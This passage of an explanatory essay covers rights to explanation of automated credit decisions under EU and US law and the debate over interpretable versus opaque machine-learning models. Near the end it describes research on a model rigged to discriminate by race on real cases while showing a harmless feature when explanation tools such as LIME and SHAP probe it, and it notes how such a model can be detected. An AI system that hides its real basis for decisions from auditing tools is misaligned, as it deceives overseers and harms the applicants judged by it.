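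Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017) disagreed in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist in the General Data Protection Regulation*. They argued that a recital cannot create a right that the articles leave out. They also noted that Article 15 refers to the "envisaged" consequences of processing. They thought this suggested general information about a system, which a company could provide before the system made any decisions, rather than the reasons for one person's result.

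### A phone contract for 10 euros a month

The Court of Justice of the European Union settled much of this dispute in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused an Austrian customer, known as CK, a contract for 10 euros a month because her credit standing was too low according to an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet.

The agency told CK that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". It also sent her a score that indicated very good credit, which did not fit with the refusal. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that she was entitled to more information, but the city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the agency had already done enough. CK went to court again, and that court's expert thought she should receive the data used, the mathematical formula, her value for each factor, and the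 ranges within which different data led to the same value. To let her check these, the agency would also have to supply a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

The Court of Justice held that Article 15 provides "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism works and of the result in the person's own case. It reasoned that the right to contest a decision is of little use to people who do not know the reasons for it. The court thus reached the same conclusion as Goodman and Flaxman, though Wachter and colleagues had good reason to think the text left the question open.

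The Court did not adopt the expert's list, but said that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. This makes sense, because a description can be complete without helping its reader understand. The ten-entry table of the five-state Turing machine, for example, contains the whole program, but most people cannot tell from it why the machine stops. The Court added that a company must explain its system even if the system is complicated. For a credit profile, it may be enough to tell the person how much different data about her would have changed the result.

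A short explanation is harder to verify than a formula, which matters here because the agency's information seemed to contradict its own assessment. The Court ruled that the agency would have to explain any difference between the two results. If a company believes the necessary information includes a trade secret, it must give that information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. Austria could not keep a rule that normally put trade secrets first.

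Companies can't easily avoid these duties by dividing the work between them. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that in 2023 the Court ruled on a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It decided that calculating a score can itself count as an automated decision when another company "draws strongly" on the score to decide whether to offer someone a contract.

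### Duties under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds rules for uses it classes as high-risk, including assessing people's credit. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 13*, the maker of such a system must make it transparent enough for the organisation using it, such as a bank, to interpret its output and use it appropriately.

Article 86 of the AI Act gives the applicant the right to ask the bank for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). This right also covers decisions a person makes with the help of a system's output, whereas Article 22 of the GDPR covers only fully automated ones. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so AlgoSoc regards it as relevant only to people who have no right to an explanation under the GDPR.

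The EU changed the timetable in July 2026. Under the amending regulation, published on EUR-Lex, Article 13 will apply to credit scoring and other listed uses from 2 December 2027, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028. Article 86 formally began to apply on 2 August 2026, but it has almost no practical effect for now because the EU also postponed the rules for classifying systems as high-risk. Until those rules apply, no system counts as high-risk, according to a Council of the EU presentation on the planned delay.

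Some banks may avoid the new duties for longer, because the amended Act covers high-risk systems already in use before the relevant date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2030. The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in the same package, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that these were still under negotiation.

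### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders had to give reasons long before either European law existed. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 and Regulation B, which implements it, a rejected applicant has a right to the specific principal reasons. A lender cannot merely say that she failed to reach the required score. But the official commentary on the regulation does not require the lender to explain how or why a factor counted against her. If the age of the car she wanted to buy was a principal reason, for example, the lender must name it, even if the applicant cannot see what it has to do with her creditworthiness.

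The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) enforces these rules for many lenders. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), it took the position that a lender may not use a complex algorithm if doing so prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons. This position came close to making a certain kind of understanding a condition for using a model.

The CFPB withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025 (*Withdrawn Guidance*). It withdrew 67 documents that day and said this was "not necessarily final", according to America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*. The Bureau did not object specifically to the circular's reading of the law. The statute and the regulation still require specific reasons and contain no exception for complicated models. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) explains how lawyers can still use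 the withdrawn documents in court.

### One refused loan under each rule

Suppose a lender gives applicants points for four factors and automatically rejects anyone with fewer than 100. One applicant gets 90:

| Factor | Her points | Average for applicants who only just passed | Average for all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 25 | 30 | 33 |
| Existing debt | 15 | 27 | 28 |
| Length of credit history | 10 | 14 | 26 |
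| Record of payments | 40 | 30 | 35 |

The commentary on Regulation B describes two acceptable ways to choose the principal reasons. The lender can pick the factors on which she scored furthest below applicants who only just passed, which are her debt (12 points) and income (5 points). Or it can compare her with all applicants, which gives her short credit history (16 points) and debt (13 points). Both answers are accurate, but even with a fully readable model like this one, the reasons depend on a comparison that is not part of the model.

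Suppose also that every 500 euros less debt earns one more point, and so does every 1,000 euros more income. She needed 10 points, so she would have got the loan with 5,000 euros less debt or 10,000 euros more income. The lender could then meet the different duties roughly as follows:

| Rule | What the lender or the model's maker might provide |
|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | "We used your income, debts, credit history and payment record. With 5,000 euros less debt, you would have passed." She can also contest the decision and ask for a person to review it. |
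| AI Act, Article 13 | The maker gives the lender instructions that explain what a score of 90 means and how far to rely on it. |
| AI Act, Article 86 | "A score below 100 led to your rejection. Your debts were one of the main factors." |
| US credit law | "Principal reasons: amount of existing debt; length of credit history." |

The European explanation would be useful if, for example, the lender's records still included a 5,000-euro debt that she had already repaid. She would know what to dispute and that correcting the record would change the result. The American notice would also direct her to the debt, but she would not know whether the correction would be enough.

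Now suppose the lender replaces the points with a neural network. It can still change the debt figure, run the network again and see whether the answer changes, without knowing what any neuron does. A single run is enough to confirm that a particular change works. Finding the smallest such change may be very hard, as Barceló and colleagues proved for networks in general, but the law does not require it.

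These laws therefore require knowing only which facts about a person affected a decision and, in some cases, how different facts would have changed it. None of them requires a full mechanistic explanation, so a lender could comply without being able to follow the network's calculations. The reasons must be true, but they may reveal a bad rule without correcting it. For example, a hospital could have truthfully told a patient that having asthma had lowered her predicted risk of dying from pneumonia.

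### Breiman's case for opaque models

A lender could also avoid the difficulty by using a model that makes the reasons for its decisions easy to read. If such models predicted less well, the lender would refuse more people who would have repaid and accept more who would not. In *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001), the statistician Leo Breiman argued that simple, interpretable functions do not usually make the most accurate predictors.

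Breiman had recently developed the random forest, a method that builds many decision trees, each with some random variation, and takes a majority vote. A person can follow one tree but not the combined effect of a hundred. Single trees misidentified 12.4% of printed letters, and forests 3.4%. The difference was much smaller on a set of diabetes records, where single trees were wrong 25.3% of the time and forests 24.2%.

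Breiman also denied that people necessarily learn more about the world from a readable model. The goal, he wrote, is "not interpretability, but accurate information". Earlier researchers had used logistic regression to study which hepatitis patients died. Its error rate was 17.4%, compared with 12.3% for a random forest, and different variables ranked as important in the forest. Breiman argued that if a model predicts badly, the conclusions people draw from it may be wrong, however clear they seem.

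Breiman also noticed that many different models may predict almost equally well while implying different explanations of the data. There are 142,506 ways to choose just 5 of 30 variables for a linear model, for example. He called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. He took it as a reason not to believe the explanation drawn from any one simple model, though the effect later became important to his opponents.

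### Rudin's case against them

Cynthia Rudin drew nearly the opposite conclusion in *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* (2019). She argued that if many models are about equally accurate, at least one is likely to be simple enough to read. Her claim was mainly about tables of meaningful features, such as age or debt, not raw images.

Suppose a lender's most accurate rule is to refuse anyone whose debts exceed 41.37% of income, but every limit between 38% and 44% works almost as well. The lender can choose 40% and lose little accuracy. If only limits between 41.3% and 41.4% worked well, any round number would be noticeably less accurate. Semenova, Rudin and Parr generalized this argument in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models*. If every complicated model has a simple one close enough to it, and the set of accurate models is wide enough,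 that set must contain a simple model.

Chance can make the set wider. Whether people repay a loan depends partly on later illnesses and job losses, which no application form records. When much of the outcome is unpredictable, a complicated model has fewer reliable details to exploit, and a simple one may do equally well. This is a good argument, but it shows only that such a simple model is likely to exist. Rudin accepts that finding it can be computationally hard.

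Rudin had some practical evidence from lending. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition in which teams had to build an opaque model of home loans and then explain it. Her team found that the accuracy of different methods varied by less than one percentage point, which could have been due to chance, so it submitted a readable model instead. This is only one dataset, but it concerns the kind of decision that credit laws cover.

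### Two facts and a commercial score

A better-known comparison concerns COMPAS, a commercial program that some American courts use to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. In *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (2018), Julia Dressel and Hany Farid studied 7,214 defendants in Broward County, Florida. They compared the program's predictions with their own models:

| Method | Correct predictions |
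|---|---|
| COMPAS | 65.4% |
| Linear model with seven features | 66.6% |
| Linear model with two features | 66.8% |
| Nonlinear model with seven features | 65.2% |

The two features were the defendant's age and number of previous convictions. COMPAS comes with a 137-item questionnaire, although the company replied that its reoffending score uses only six of the items. Dressel and Farid also asked people recruited online to judge defendants from short descriptions. The majority view in groups of 20 was right 67.0% of the time.

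Rudin gives an even simpler rule that was about as accurate as COMPAS. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three.

These results count strongly against paying for a secret score, but they are weaker evidence about opaque models in general. COMPAS is opaque because its maker keeps it secret. Its formula may be simple, so the comparison with it does not show that a simple model can match a complicated one. The nonlinear model is more relevant because it could use combinations of features that the linear ones could not. It still did no better, perhaps because the records contain little more to learn.

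None of the methods was very accurate. About 45% of the defendants were arrested again within two years, so a program that always predicted that a defendant would not be arrested again would have been right about 55% of the time. Like COMPAS, the two-feature model wrongly predicted reoffending more often for Black defendants than for White ones, although race was not one of its features. Because the model is readable, people can see that it relies on previous convictions and argue about whether it should.

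### Where opaque models are more accurate

In images and language, the evidence favours Breiman. A pixel has no fixed meaning, so a short rule about individual pixels is of little use. On handwritten digits, the trained network tested by Goworek and colleagues did much better than a method that compared each image with average pictures. Nobody has built a readable model that can translate or write as well as a large language model. Gao and colleagues trained language models that are more readable, but these were small and needed far more computing than ordinary models of similar ability.

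Rudin and her colleagues have also tried to make image networks more readable. Their *This Looks Like That* (2019) described a network that classifies a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with parts of training images, such as a particular kind of wing. It was at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate than ordinary versions of the same networks. But *This Looks Like That... Does It?* (2021) found that barely visible changes to a photograph could make such a network match body parts that looked nothing alike. Users who could see which parts the network had matched could therefore still be wrong about why it matched them.

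TabPFN challenges Rudin more directly, because it works on tables. To build it, Hollmann, Müller and colleagues trained a transformer on millions of artificial tables (*Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, 2025). Given a new table with some of the answers filled in, it predicts the missing ones without further training. On tables with up to 10,000 rows, it did better in 2.8 seconds than a combination of the strongest earlier methods did after four hours of tuning.

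On classification tasks, TabPFN had an average score of 0.939, compared with 0.752 for CatBoost, a popular method that combines many decision trees. These scores measure relative performance. For each table, the researchers gave the best method 1 and the worst 0, and placed the others in between, so AUCs of 0.900, 0.905 and 0.910 would become scores of 0, 0.5 and 1. The improvement was consistent, but it may have been small on many tables.

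Most of TabPFN's strong competitors were large combinations of decision trees, which people can't easily read either. The tests included ordinary linear models, which did much worse overall, but not the carefully built rule lists and scoring systems that Rudin recommends. The results therefore show that opaque methods for tabular data are still improving, but not how much accuracy a good readable model would lose on a particular dataset. A lender can measure that loss by building both kinds of model and testing them on the same past loans. If the readable model's accuracy is within a fraction of a percentage point of the opaque one's, the opaque one is hard to justify. If the difference is large, the readable model could harm applicants too, because it would misjudge more of them.

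### Whether an explanation can be faithful

A lender that keeps the opaque model will probably rely on post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after training. Rudin thinks these cannot be fully faithful to the model. She argues that an explanation matching everything the model computes would be equal to the model, making the original unnecessary, so any other explanation must be wrong somewhere. An explanation that agrees with the model in 90% of cases could give misleading reasons to one in ten rejected applicants.

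The journalists at ProPublica who investigated COMPAS in 2016 illustrate her worry. They fitted their own formula to the program's scores, and it suggested that the scores depended on race even after they had taken age and criminal history into account. Rudin objects that this was a fact about their formula. If COMPAS treats age in a more complicated way than the formula allowed, race could appear to matter when the program does not use it. (ProPublica's finding that COMPAS made different kinds of mistakes about Black and White defendants does not depend on the formula.)

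Her argument works well against a simpler model meant to stand in for the whole original, but other explanations can be incomplete without being false. The rules for the five-state Turing machine's block of 1s omit almost every step of the run, yet they show exactly when it stops. Likewise, "with 5,000 euros less debt, you would have passed" omits nearly everything about the lender's network, but running the network once can show that it is true. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed explanations of this kind in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), and the Court's suggestion about varying a person's data closely resembles them.

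Such a statement can be true and still unhelpful. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2020), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, point out that someone has to choose which of many true statements to give, and that changing one fact in real life may change others. The rejected applicant could have passed with less debt or more income. If the lender mentions only income, she may take a better-paid job, and a model that also counts time with an employer might then lower her score. Defenders of approximate explanations, including those who wrote about medical AI, reply that an imperfect account can still help its users. Such an account may be enough for a developer looking for faults, but a rejected applicant needs the correct reasons for her own case.

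A lender could also rig a model to hide discrimination. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues attacked two popular methods that explain a decision by changing the inputs and observing how the output varies. Many of the altered inputs look unlike real cases, so the researchers built a model that discriminated by race on real cases but relied on a harmless feature when it detected an artificial one. The explanations often listed the harmless feature as the main reason for the decision.

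Someone could detect the same model by comparing its decisions about real applicants who differed in race but were otherwise alike. An applicant cannot make this comparison with only her own letter, but an authority or court could if it received the lender's model and records. Under the 2025 ruling, a lender that considers such information a trade secret must still hand over whatever the explanation requires.
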